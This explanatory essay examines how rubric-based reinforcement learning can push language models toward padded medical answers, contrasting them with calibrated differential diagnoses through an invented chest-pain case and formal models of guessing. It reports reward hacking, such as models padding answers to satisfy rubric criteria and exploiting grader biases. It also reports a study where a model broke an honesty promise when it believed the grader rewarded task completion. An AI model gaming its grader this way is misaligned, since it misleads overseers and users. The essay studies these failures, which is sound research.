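# Telling honest comprehensiveness and calibrated hedging from answers that list everything to score points

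## Why a long list can be good judgement or point collecting

When nobody can answer a question with certainty, a good reply often names several possibilities. Doctors reason this way about symptoms, and a chatbot may reasonably do the same when replying to a worried person. Since 2025, though, developers have increasingly trained the language models behind chatbots on scores from checklists, and most of the points on these checklists are for things a reply includes. A reply can therefore be long because the evidence leaves a lot open, or because including more earns more points. The two kinds of reply may look almost alike, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the scoring works and what a list of possibilities is for.

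### How a rubric reward works

Language models learn part of their behaviour by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer receives a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. For mathematics and code, a program can compute the score by checking the final number or running tests. Most of what people ask can't be checked this way. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an introduction for practitioners, presents rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to these requests. With a rubric, developers break "quality" into small questions that another model can answer one at a time.

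A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a weight, against which a grader scores an answer. The grader is usually a language model too, and in the common set-up it returns a plain yes or no for each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of yeses:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $s_j$ is 1 if the grader finds the criterion satisfied and 0 if not. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, divide by the total weight so that scores are on the same scale whether a question's rubric is long or short. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this normalised weighted sum the standard choice but points out that an answer that misses the critical criterion can make up the lost points on easier ones.

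A rubric that Gunjal and colleagues print makes this concrete. The question concerns a 65-kilogram man whose blood has become dangerously acidic: how much sodium bicarbonate should he get in the first four hours? A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer starts with about 150, for safety. The rubric offers 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending about 150, 4 for explaining why treatment starts with a partial dose, 3 for showing the arithmetic, 3 for using the patient's own values and 2 for interpreting one of his blood results. A seventh criterion takes off a point for ignoring the danger of overcorrection. Now suppose an answer does everything except name the dose. It advises giving part of the 780 at first and never specifies how much, which is the one thing the question asked. It keeps 17 of the 22 positive points, or 77%. (A strict grader might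 refuse the arithmetic points as well, since that criterion also mentions the adjusted dose. The score would then be 64%.)

Gunjal and colleagues also used a language model to write rubrics for some 20,000 medical questions, about half of them on diagnosis. For each question, the model produced criteria from a reference answer and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In the training runs that used a weighted sum of the criteria, an essential criterion counted 1.0 and an optional one 0.3, so four optional facts added more to the score than one essential fact.

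In each round of training, the model writes 16 answers to each question and the grader scores them all. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares each answer's score with those of the rest of its group and shifts the model towards the better-scoring answers. A criterion that all 16 answers satisfy therefore has no effect. If only a few satisfy it, perhaps because of a stray extra sentence, the model shifts towards whatever those few did.

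Gunjal and colleagues also tried a looser variant, in which the grader reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark out of ten. They tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. A small model trained this way scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% when trained on a single mark given without a rubric. In their main comparison, the weighted sum did somewhat worse than the single mark based on the rubric, but it shows how many points each criterion earned.

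### What the criteria pay for

Shan and Shao (2026) compare nineteen methods in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Some are for research agents, image models and audio, so rubric-guided training has spread well beyond medicine. They also stress that rubrics are written in ordinary prose and share its ambiguities. The content of the criteria therefore matters as much as the formula.

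In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by containing something, such as the name of a diagnosis, a disclaimer or a heading, from absence-based criteria, which it meets by avoiding something, such as a false or needless statement. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 questions and found that presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%. The split was less uneven in HealthBench, at 76.1% and 22.5%. Their explanation, which seems right, is that rubric writers can list the facts that belong in a good answer but can hardly list every way an answer might mislead, wander or overstate.

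Rubrics also differ in how they score the absence of a fault. Gunjal and colleagues phrase the criterion positively ("avoids misinformation") and award points for it like any other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a fault a negative weight, which lowers the total. Mahmoud and colleagues award the weight whenever the fault is absent, so a blank answer would earn some points.

An answer's coverage is the weighted share of a rubric's criteria that it satisfies. When all the weights are positive, coverage equals the reward. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, treat coverage as a form of recall, which measures how much of the wanted material an answer includes, regardless of what else it contains. Adding a sentence that meets another criterion raises coverage by that criterion's share of the weight, while adding one that meets none does not lower the reward unless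 some criterion forbids it. Padding is content included because it may earn points, though it does not help the reader. In experiments, training on coverage alone made answers longer and less to the point.

### What a doctor's list is for

Doctors have long had a disciplined way to list possibilities, called a differential diagnosis. It is the set of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, in an order that guides what to do next. In *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies*, a chapter of the MSD Manual for clinicians, Mandell says each condition should ideally have an estimated probability that changes with the evidence. For example, if a patient with chest pain also has a swollen, tender leg, a clot in the lung becomes more likely. Probability is not the only consideration. In the interview *W. Scott Richardson, MD, discusses differential diagnosis*, the internist describes a differential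 as covering both what the doctor thinks the patient has and "what we want to make sure it isn't".

A list can be long and still show good judgement. *Pleuritic Chest Pain* (Reamy, Williams and Odom, 2017), a review for family doctors of chest pain that sharpens with each breath, includes a table of more than fifty causes, down to Mediterranean spotted fever. A doctor with a puzzling patient may need the whole table. But the review also advises doctors to consider six dangerous conditions first, and it identifies the most common of these as pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks a blood vessel in the lungs. Pulmonary embolism is the cause in 5% to 21% of patients who come to an emergency department with this pain.

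### A chest pain after a flight

The case that follows is invented, percentages included, and will serve as the running example. A person has come off a long flight. A sharp pain starts suddenly in the chest and gets worse with every breath in. The person describes this to a chatbot, adds nothing else, and asks what it could be. Suppose the evidence supports these probabilities:

| Cause | What it is | Probability |
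|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | a clot blocking a blood vessel in the lungs | 45% |
| Muscle strain | a pulled muscle in the chest wall | 25% |
| Pneumonia | an infection of the lung | 15% |
| Pericarditis | inflammation of the sac around the heart | 9% |
| Pneumothorax | air between the lung and the chest wall | 5% |
| Aortic dissection | a tear in the wall of the body's main artery | 1% |

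The figures add up to 100%, which leaves almost no probability for any other cause. This is a simplification, because heart attack is among the six dangerous conditions in Reamy and colleagues' review, and a real doctor would want to rule it out.

The 45% estimate for embolism is on the high side. Reyes and Abe (2026) report that long flights might raise the risk of a clot two- to fourfold, in *Deep Vein Thrombosis and Pulmonary Embolism*, a chapter of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's handbook on travel medicine. The studies disagree, and the absolute risk is small, about one clot in 5,000 flights of more than four hours. But this person already has the pain, so the emergency-department range of 5% to 21% is a better starting point. Multiplying the odds behind that range by two to four gives a probability of about 10% to just over 50%. This calculation is crude, and a real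 patient's probability might well be lower.

Here are four answers that the chatbot might give.

- Answer A: "The likeliest cause is a blood clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism). Go to an emergency department today. A strained muscle or pneumonia could also explain the pain. A tear in the aorta is unlikely, but the doctors must check for it."
- Answer B: "Pain on breathing can come from lupus, pneumonia, pancreatitis, muscle strain, tuberculosis, heart failure, aortic dissection, asbestosis, pulmonary embolism, rheumatoid arthritis, pericarditis, sickle cell crisis, heart attack, pneumothorax or familial Mediterranean fever." A few sentences on each cause follow, and then: "Some of these are serious, so go to an emergency department today. Keep a note of any change in your symptoms."
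- Answer C: "This is a pulmonary embolism. Go to an emergency department now."
- Answer D: "Many things can cause chest pain. It would be best to see a doctor."

The advice in A, B and C is sound. On its *Pulmonary embolism* page, Britain's NHS tells people with chest pain to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department, and not to drive themselves there.

C recommends the right action but overstates the rest. On the invented figures, its diagnosis is wrong 55 times in 100, and a patient who repeats it at the hospital desk may lead staff towards premature closure. *Embracing Uncertainty*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, defines this as failing to consider reasonable alternatives after a first impression. Doctors sometimes talk like C too. In *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, an experiment with written cases, half of the doctors presented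 irritable bowel syndrome as a firm diagnosis for a patient whose bowel habits had changed, and only one said explicitly that it might be wrong.

D has the opposite problem. It is nearly all hedge, which is wording that lowers the confidence expressed in a claim, such as "probably" or "cannot exclude". It has almost no commitment, which means saying which possibility is favoured, or what to do, so that the answer can be wrong. Nothing the hospital finds could prove D mistaken, and "see a doctor" could mean tonight or next month. An answer can hedge and commit at the same time. A commits to embolism by calling it "likeliest", which still allows for another cause, and "unlikely" lowers the claim about the aorta without dropping it. About half of the doctors in the same experiment described their diagnoses this way, using phrases such as "most likely". Mandell warns that doctors and patients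 may both misread such words and prefers numbers where they exist, so A could still be improved.

A and B are much harder to tell apart by their content. A names embolism, strain, pneumonia and dissection, and sends the person to an emergency department today. B includes all of this. It also lists pericarditis and pneumothorax, which A omits although they account for 14% between them, and nine other causes, all of which appear in Reamy and colleagues' table. All fifteen are real causes of this kind of pain, so B is the more complete list.

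Yet few people with that pain would be better off with B. The clot is ninth in the list, between asbestosis and rheumatoid arthritis, and nothing marks it as more likely than the others. The most important instruction comes after fifteen explanations, where someone frightened and short of breath may never reach it. The text also doesn't show whether B came from an anxious writer who wanted to leave nothing out or a model whose training rewarded it for each explanation it named. What does A have that B lacks, and can a score that adds up separate yes-or-no judgements measure it?

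## What makes coverage reward-driven

If training on points produced B's long list, the list is reward-driven coverage, meaning breadth that a model produces because it was rewarded for it, regardless of the evidence in the case. This definition combines a claim about the answer's history with a claim about what the model would do in other cases, and it doesn't address whether the breadth helps anyone. History, behaviour and helpfulness don't always go together, so they are worth considering separately.

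### Origin, sensitivity and value

On the origin account, coverage is reward-driven if the points explain why the model wrote it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the general fault as right outputs for the wrong reasons. One of its examples is a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of learning the signs of the disease.

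"Why the model wrote it" is ambiguous, though. Training can make long lists more frequent in a model that has no representation of a grader. Alternatively, the model may represent its grader and act on what it believes the grader rewards, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. A good rubric would also reward answer A, so points could explain that answer too, and a history of reward can't be the fault by itself. Whether an answer is at fault depends on what the reward taught the model to respond to.

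The sensitivity account asks about that directly. Would the list change if the evidence changed? Would it change if only the scoring changed?

| When the evidence changes, the list | When only the scoring changes, the list | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| moves | stays | The model weighs the case |
| stays | moves | The coverage is reward-driven |
| moves | moves | The model weighs the case but also caters to the scoring |
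| stays | stays | The model has a fixed habit, whatever its source |

The bottom row is harder to test because a habit learned in training remains when somebody edits the rubric afterwards. To expose the habit, "if the scoring changed" has to mean retraining the model under different criteria, which is expensive.

Højmark and colleagues found an easier method for models that hold beliefs about their grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other the preferences are reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents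 in which the grader rewards completion, and 9% after training on those in which it rewards honesty. The figures for an earlier checkpoint were 40% and 24%. So sensitivity to scoring is measurable, and in this run it grew with training. Nobody seems to have run the experiment on lists of diagnoses, however.

On the value account, coverage is reward-driven when the extra breadth doesn't leave the reader better off, whatever the reason for including it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) define reward hacking similarly in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They treat a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Hacking occurs when training raises the bias while true quality stays flat or falls.

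Suppose two models write answer A, word for word. One mentions a tear in the aorta because missing it could be fatal. The other mentions it because the criterion "names aortic dissection" has earned points on many questions about chest pain. The origin account distinguishes the two answers. The sensitivity account does too, but only when we compare the models on other cases. If the patient instead has a mild ache over one rib that has come and gone for three years, the second model will probably still bring up the aorta. The value account treats the two answers as equal, which is surely right for the person reading one of them.

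A padded answer that happens to help is harder to classify. Suppose the person who receives answer B has sickle cell disease and didn't think to mention it, and the twelfth item on the list prompts them to tell the nurse at the hospital. Under the origin and sensitivity accounts, the coverage is still reward-driven, because the item came from point collecting and the model would have listed it for anybody. Under the value account, the classification depends on whether one judges the answer in hindsight, when the item has helped, or in advance, by how well B serves everyone who might send that message. Most of them would only have had one more explanation to read before the advice. Judging in advance seems better, because an answer can only use what the message contains. Either way, the item isn't padding for this reader, since padding by definition doesn't help, but the coverage remains reward-driven.

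Such lucky cases may be common early in training. Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a grader, such as a bonus for using certain words or for praising one's own answer, and recorded when a small model began to exploit each one. In their instruction-following runs, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers than in failed ones (an odds ratio of 1.09), and exploitation began around step 116. Self-praise was more common in failed answers (0.53), and the model didn't begin to exploit it until about step 478. Across six runs, exploitation tended to begin sooner for features that accompanied good work. If extra diagnoses behave the same way, a model would first learn to list them on questions where a long list is useful, then carry the habit to questions where it isn't.

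### Can a grader tell from one answer?

In training, a grader usually scores one answer at a time. There is a simple argument that it can't detect reward-driven coverage:

1. The grader sees only text: the question, the answer and the rubric.
2. The same answer can come from a model that weighed the case or from one that collects points.
3. If the text is the same, the grader has the same grounds for its verdict, whichever model wrote it.
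4. So the grader cannot tell which kind of model wrote the answer.

Premise 1 describes the usual set-up. Developers could change this by also showing the grader the model's reasoning, which would sometimes help. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts. But they took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a model can act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

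Premise 2 is true but weaker than it looks. It establishes that both kinds of model *can* write the text, not that they are equally likely to. Bayes' rule shows what difference this makes. For an answer $t$,

$$\frac{P(\text{points}\mid t)}{P(\text{judgement}\mid t)}=\frac{P(t\mid \text{points})}{P(t\mid \text{judgement})}\times\frac{P(\text{points})}{P(\text{judgement})}$$

If both kinds of model write A equally often, the middle fraction is 1 and A doesn't help the grader tell them apart. But if point collectors write answers like B ten times as often as careful models do, a grader that started at even odds should be about 91% confident that B came from a point collector. The argument therefore shows only that a single answer can't prove which kind of model wrote it. A list that puts lupus first and the clot ninth is still evidence that a point collector wrote it.

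The closest experiments on how well graders use such evidence involve software agents. In *BenchShield* (2026), a language model had to decide whether an agent had cheated, given the task, the transcript and the result but no record of how the score was produced. It was right 36.4% of the time. By majority vote over three attempts, it missed 65% of the cheats and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs as cheating. This result may not carry over to medical answers, because cheating on software tasks often depends on facts outside the transcript, such as what the scoring program checks. But it suggests that a model looking for cheating in a single transcript is a poor detector.

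One reply to the argument is that the two kinds of model diverge over many cases, even if they agree on one. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026), the best model detected cheating better when it could compare coding transcripts, scoring 63% when it saw several together and 45% when it judged each alone. The score is an average of F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms. Rubric training can also leave a visible pattern across answers. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that when every training step used the full rubric, the models' answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. One such answer might pass for tidy formatting, but it is hard to attribute the format to the question when every answer has it.

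The usual training algorithm compares only answers to the same question, so the comparison can't show whether the list would have changed if the evidence had been different.

Testing more cases doesn't completely settle the matter either. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes the problem. Two hypotheses about a model are equivalent under a test if they predict the same distribution of everything the tester can observe. A test can verify a hypothesis only if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it. If a model can respond to signs that it is being tested, good behaviour on any finite set of cases shows only that it belongs to the class of models that behave well on those cases, and models in that class may behave differently elsewhere. As with a single answer, this limits certainty, but a large and varied test still excludes many bad models.

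The other reply is that origin may not matter when scoring one answer. The person with chest pain gets the same help from A whichever model wrote it, and it would be odd to mark down a good answer because of its origin. I think this is correct for a single answer, but a hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know what the model will write for the next patient, and two models that both give A may answer that patient differently. Sensitivity is therefore a better standard than value for judging a model, though value is the right standard for judging an answer. Origin matters mostly to developers, who need to know what to fix.

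### Changing one finding

The sensitivity account suggests a practical test: change one finding in a case and check whether the list moves.

Suppose the person with chest pain after the flight feels the same pain when the sore spot is pressed. If this happens in 80% of people with a muscle strain and 20% of people with any of the other causes (invented figures, like the original ones), the probability of strain rises from 25% to 57%, and that of pulmonary embolism falls from 45% to 26%. A model that weighs the case should now put strain first, but keep the clot second and still send the person to hospital today, because a one-in-four chance of a clot is too high to ignore. A model with B's habits would print the same fifteen causes in the same order.

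The test also needs a control, because language models vary their answers even when the prompt stays the same. A model that shuffles its list at random would sometimes appear to respond to the edit. A second edit that shouldn't matter, such as changing the airline's name, can serve as the control. With several answers to each version, one can compare how often strain ranks above embolism. If it does so in 80% of answers after the tender spot is added and 10% after the airline is changed, the difference is 70 percentage points. A model that shuffles at random would show a difference close to zero.

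Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *MedEinst*, with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. They started from cases in which two diagnoses were almost equally probable. A language model then replaced the findings that favoured the correct diagnosis with findings that favoured its rival, and left the rest unchanged. They measured how often a tested model that diagnosed the original case correctly gave the same diagnosis for the altered case. GPT-5 did so 51.9% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 43.0%, though newer models have since replaced both. Pulmonary embolism was among the diseases with the highest rates.

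The answers often stayed the same when they should have changed, but this doesn't show that rubric points were the cause. Chen and colleagues attribute it to strong associations between symptoms and the diseases that usually go with them. In more than 35% of its errors, GPT-5 missed the decisive finding altogether. The paired test can therefore show that an answer ignores the evidence, but not why. Attributing this to the reward also requires varying the scoring. The benchmark also scored only a single diagnosis, so it can't show whether a longer list would have been reordered correctly.

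Good pairs are difficult to make. The editing instructions in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) let the model negate, remove, insert, intensify, weaken or replace one group of related findings, but require it to preserve everything else exactly. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models tried to make small edits that would change the correct answer to a specified alternative, and only 228 of 900 attempts were valid. In 57.3% of the failures, the edit was plausible but too weak to change the correct answer. Such a pair would be unfair to an honest model, whose diagnosis should not change. Screening can help. Chen and colleagues kept only pairs that at least two of three language models approved, and when four physicians checked 1,500 of them, 96.1% passed.

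In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) use pairs of questions in training. They match each question with a version that changes one relevant fact, such as a patient's age from 40 to 60, and write a rubric for each. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, models trained with their full method scored 6 to 20 percentage points higher than models trained with a fixed rubric and grader. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the pairs, because every variant they tested with a component removed still used pairs.

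Fan and Yoon's reward also leaves a loophole for long lists, because it scores each answer only against its own rubric. If embolism earns credit under one rubric and strain under the other, the same list of fifteen causes can satisfy both. The reward does include a factor for relevance, coherence and concision, but even the worst rating only halves the rubric part of the reward. A reward that compared the two lists directly would close the loophole.

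### Training on an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues measured what rubric training does to an answer's value, though without paired cases. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions, each with its own rubric. In the run described here, the training grader agreed with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on about 92% of criteria, so grading errors play a smaller part than in their runs with a weaker grader. The panel compared the model's answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it.

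The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On 432 questions, the majority vote gave a clear winner both with and without the rubric. On 304 of those, the panel favoured the trained model when it had the rubric and the untrained model when it didn't. The reverse happened on 8.

The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

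| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

(The change in relevance reflects rounding.) Average answer length also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The answers became more complete but worse in nearly every other respect, which is close to the difference between A and B.

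The instructions to the judges deserve some suspicion because they disfavor long answers. They called for special attention to factual correctness and specified that an answer that "lists many items but gets several wrong" should score below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is sensible, but it could tilt the results. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against human experts only on yes-or-no criteria, not on overall preferences, so doctors might have rated the long answers higher or lower than the panel did.

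The suspected reason that training on a rubric made answers worse is the imbalance already described, with 90.2% of the weight on presence-based criteria. Satisfaction of presence-based criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%, as one would expect if the imbalance were to blame. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Criteria that ask for several items, such as three symptoms of a disease, rose from 28.0% to 46.1%, while those that require a specific factual statement rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%. A disclaimer fits almost any medical answer, so a model can add one without attending to the case.

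Another of their results suggests that a rise in coverage may require little medical knowledge. Before any training, the model earned about 25% of the available reward. When the researchers added the scoring criteria to its instructions, the same untrained model earned 75% from the same case evidence. This isn't misconduct, since a model should follow its instructions. But it means the model could already produce most of the missing content, so higher coverage after training needn't reflect better judgement about patients.

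The evidence on mechanism is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same questions through eight stages of training and found that presence-based satisfaction rose with length (a correlation of 0.53), the number of factual claims (0.44) and the number of incorrect claims (0.20). It had no relation to the *share* of claims that were wrong (−0.01). This fits the explanation that longer answers contain more mistakes because they contain more claims. It would also fit if something else in training lengthened the answers, which then happened to satisfy more criteria.

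The same pattern was weaker on HealthBench, whose criteria are less lopsided. The overall rating fell by 0.24 rather than 1.02, and answers grew 1.7-fold. The weaker effect shouldn't be credited to the better balance of the criteria, because the same trained models were answering different questions and HealthBench's criteria played no part in their training.

The evidence lacks a controlled comparison that trains the same model on the same questions but puts more of the weight on absence-based criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues propose such experiments as a next step. They trained each set-up only once, so even the size of the decline could change with another run.

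## Ranking by likelihood and where to stop the list

A model rewarded for coverage has little reason to end a list, so deciding when a list is too long requires a standard from outside the rubric. Philosophers and psychologists who study guessing have developed one, though for questions about law schools, horse races and boxes of coloured balls.

### Being right and being informative

William James observed in 1896 that believing truths and avoiding errors are different goals. Someone who cared only about avoiding errors would never commit to anything. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) studied a similar conflict in estimates of quantities. A forecast that inflation will be between 0% and 80% is almost certainly correct, but it is useless. In three studies, people ranked estimates, and their rankings fitted a model that adds accuracy and informativeness together.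 The paper suggests that diagnosis involves the same trade-off.

People will even accept some error to get a more precise estimate. Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, ran a new version of the experiment with 98 participants. One question was about the number of countries in the United Nations, which participants knew was 193. When asked which estimate was better, 76% chose "165 to 185" over "40 to 300", although only the wider range contains 193.

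*Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002) describes a simple strategy for a witness who has to say when an accident happened. The witness considers the exact minute, then a five-minute range, then wider ones, and stops at the first range they feel, say, 90% sure is right. The same rule works for lists. In the chest-pain case, embolism and strain together cover 70% of the probability, pneumonia brings the total to 85%, and pericarditis brings it to 94%, so someone who wanted to be 90% sure of naming the true cause would stop after these four.

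But suppose the same person also thinks that listing more than three causes wouldn't help a frightened patient. Then no list meets both demands. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people in this position often gave answers they were less confident in so that they could stay informative, even when they were free to be as vague as they liked. Another option is to say "don't know". Answer D's "many things can cause chest pain" is close to an unacknowledged "don't know".

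### Which lists are reasonable

Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, ask where Latif will go to law school. He has offers from four schools, and among earlier applicants with the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU.

"Yale" is a fine guess, although it is probably wrong. "Yale or Harvard" and "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" are fine too. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is an odd guess, even though it is more probable (70%) than "Yale or Harvard" (68%). So people can't simply be choosing the most probable statement, or accepting every statement above some probability.

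Following the philosopher Ben Holguín, Dorst and Mandelkern propose that a guess may have any length but must be filtered, meaning that it never includes a possibility while leaving out a more probable one. If a list names Stanford but omits the more probable Harvard, swapping them gives a list of the same length that is more likely to be right. The swap is an improvement however someone weighs accuracy against informativeness.

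Ignoring order, the six causes of the chest pain can form 63 lists, but only six are filtered, one for each length. Answer A isn't among them because it names aortic dissection but omits two likelier causes, pericarditis and pneumothorax. Its first three causes do form a filtered list, and the danger of aortic dissection may justify adding it as the fourth. Answer B passes almost automatically because it includes every cause with any real probability. Filtering can therefore reveal a poor choice of causes, but not an excessive number of them.

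A guess must also fit the question. "Yale, and it's cold in London today" is a strange reply because the weather makes the statement less likely to be true without ruling out any more schools. Dorst and Mandelkern allow additions that answer a natural follow-up, such as whether Latif will like it there. But their argument for fit only works against additions that could be false. Adding a correct explanation of asbestosis changes neither how probable an answer is nor which causes it rules out. The theory measures what an answer claims, so it doesn't penalize the true but unneeded statements that make up much of B.

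The best guess also depends on how the question is worded. "Yale" is a reasonable answer to where Latif will go, but the answer to whether he will go to Yale should be no, since he has a 62% chance of not going. Likewise, a clot is the best single answer to "what is causing this pain?", but the best answer to "is it a clot?" is "probably not", since the probability of a clot is 45%. Answer C's diagnosis would be acceptable if C presented it as a guess at the cause.

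### Putting a number on informativeness

To find the best length, Dorst and Mandelkern give each guess an expected value:

$$V = P(\text{list}) \times J^{\,s}$$

$P(\text{list})$ is the probability that the list contains the true answer, and $s$ is the share of possible answers that the list rules out. $J \geq 1$ is how much the guesser values informativeness, with $J = 1$ meaning not at all. A false guess is worth zero and a true guess is worth $J^s$, so when $J > 1$, a true guess is worth more if it rules out more answers.

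For Latif, naming all four schools has the highest value when $J$ is below 1.67. Naming three is best between 1.67 and 2.80, naming two is best between 2.80 and 10.25, and naming only Yale is best above that. Dorst and Mandelkern prove that every list length is best for some $J$ on any question in which every answer has some chance of being true.

The chest-pain case works the same way. At $J = 5$, embolism alone gives $0.45 \times 5^{5/6}$, or 1.72. Adding strain raises the probability to 70% but rules out only four of the six causes, which gives $0.70 \times 5^{4/6}$, or 2.05. The table continues down the list, adding one cause per row.

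| Last cause added | Probability that the list is right | Value at J = 5 | Best length when J is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 45% | 1.72 | above 14.2 |
| Muscle strain | 70% | 2.05 | 3.2 to 14.2 |
| Pneumonia | 85% | 1.90 | 1.8 to 3.2 |
| Pericarditis | 94% | 1.61 | 1.4 to 1.8 |
| Pneumothorax | 99% | 1.29 | 1.06 to 1.4 |
| Aortic dissection | 100% | 1.00 | below 1.06 |

Listing two causes is best at $J = 5$, but listing three is only 7% worse, so it would be silly to criticise a doctor for mentioning pneumonia. Listing only one cause or all six is harder to justify. Listing only embolism is best only for someone who thinks that correctly naming the one true cause is worth more than nine times as much as correctly saying "it's one of these six". Listing all six is best only for someone who thinks naming the true cause is worth at most about 5% more, and few people who ask what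 is wrong with them would think that.

This gives a fairly exact meaning to the complaint that a long list avoids commitment. Several lengths are defensible, and a writer who stops at two causes isn't more honest than one who stops at three. Naming every cause is defensible only if narrowing them down has almost no value, in which case there was little point in asking the question.

Dorst and Mandelkern treat $J$ as part of the guesser's state of mind, like an attitude to risk, and they don't think it has one correct value. The stakes alone don't determine it either. If someone threatens to punch you unless you guess the exact number of jellybeans in a jar, you should name a number, but the threat hasn't changed what you think. Their theory is about the guess a person holds privately, so applying it to what a chatbot writes requires a further argument. They provide part of that argument when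 they claim that people in conversation should generally communicate their best guess.

They also speculate that a specific guess is worth having because it lets people plan. If Latif is going to Yale, a friend can look at apartments in New Haven. If it is Yale or Harvard, the friend can at least check flights to the Northeast, but once Stanford is on the list there is much less to plan. For the person with chest pain, a list of two causes and a list of three lead to the same plan, which is to go to hospital today. Adding the third cause therefore makes the list less useful to this reader by a smaller amount than the formula implies, because the formula counts the causes a list rules out, whether or not ruling them out would change what anyone does.

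An older formula gives a stricter result at one end. In 1967 the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a value that, as Dorst and Mandelkern present it, comes to

$$P(\text{list}) - \frac{q\,k}{n}$$

where $k$ is the number of possibilities on the list, $n$ is the number available, and $q$ is a "boldness" between 0 and 1. Each extra item costs $q/n$, so the best list contains every possibility whose probability exceeds that cost. With six causes, the cost can't be more than 16.7%. Strain has a probability of 25%, so it belongs on the list even at maximum boldness, and embolism alone is never the best answer. At the other end the two formulas agree, since dissection earns its place only when $q$ is below 0.06.

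Dorst and Mandelkern object to how Levi's formula ranks poor guesses. A contradiction always scores zero, but "he'll go to Yale" can score below zero as an answer to "will he go to Yale?". The formula would then rank "he will and he won't" as the better guess. This is a defect in a theory of how people compare guesses, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know which list is best.

### When remote possibilities change the best list

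Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, accepts the trade-off but argues that $J^s$ measures informativeness badly. One of his examples is a golf tournament in which Tiger Woods has a 98% chance of winning, Phil Mickelson has 1%, and everybody else shares the last 1%. If "everybody else" counts as one possibility, "Woods" beats "Woods or Mickelson" whenever $J$ is above 1.03. If the other players are counted separately and $J = 5$, "Woods or Mickelson" becomes the better guess once there are 157 of them, though neither man's chances have changed.

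The same thing happens in the chest pain example if we add the nine extra causes in answer B to the six possible answers and give each almost no probability. The value of $J$ above which listing embolism alone is best rises from 14.2 to about 750. At $J = 5$, the best list grows from two causes to three. Counting lupus and asbestosis as possible answers makes a longer list look better, although the patient's condition hasn't changed.

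Skipper replaces the share of answers ruled out with a logarithm:

$$V = P(\text{list}) \times J^{\,\ln(n/k)}$$

Here $n$ is again the number of possible answers and $k$ the number on the list. Under this formula, the choice between two lists depends only on their probabilities and lengths, so remote possibilities that neither list mentions don't affect it. In the chest pain example, listing embolism alone is best when $J$ is above 1.89, listing two causes is best between 1.61 and 1.89, and listing all six is best only below 1.06. These values of $J$ aren't directly comparable to those in the original formula, which uses a different scale. Adding the nine remote causes doesn't change the thresholds between listing one, two and three causes.

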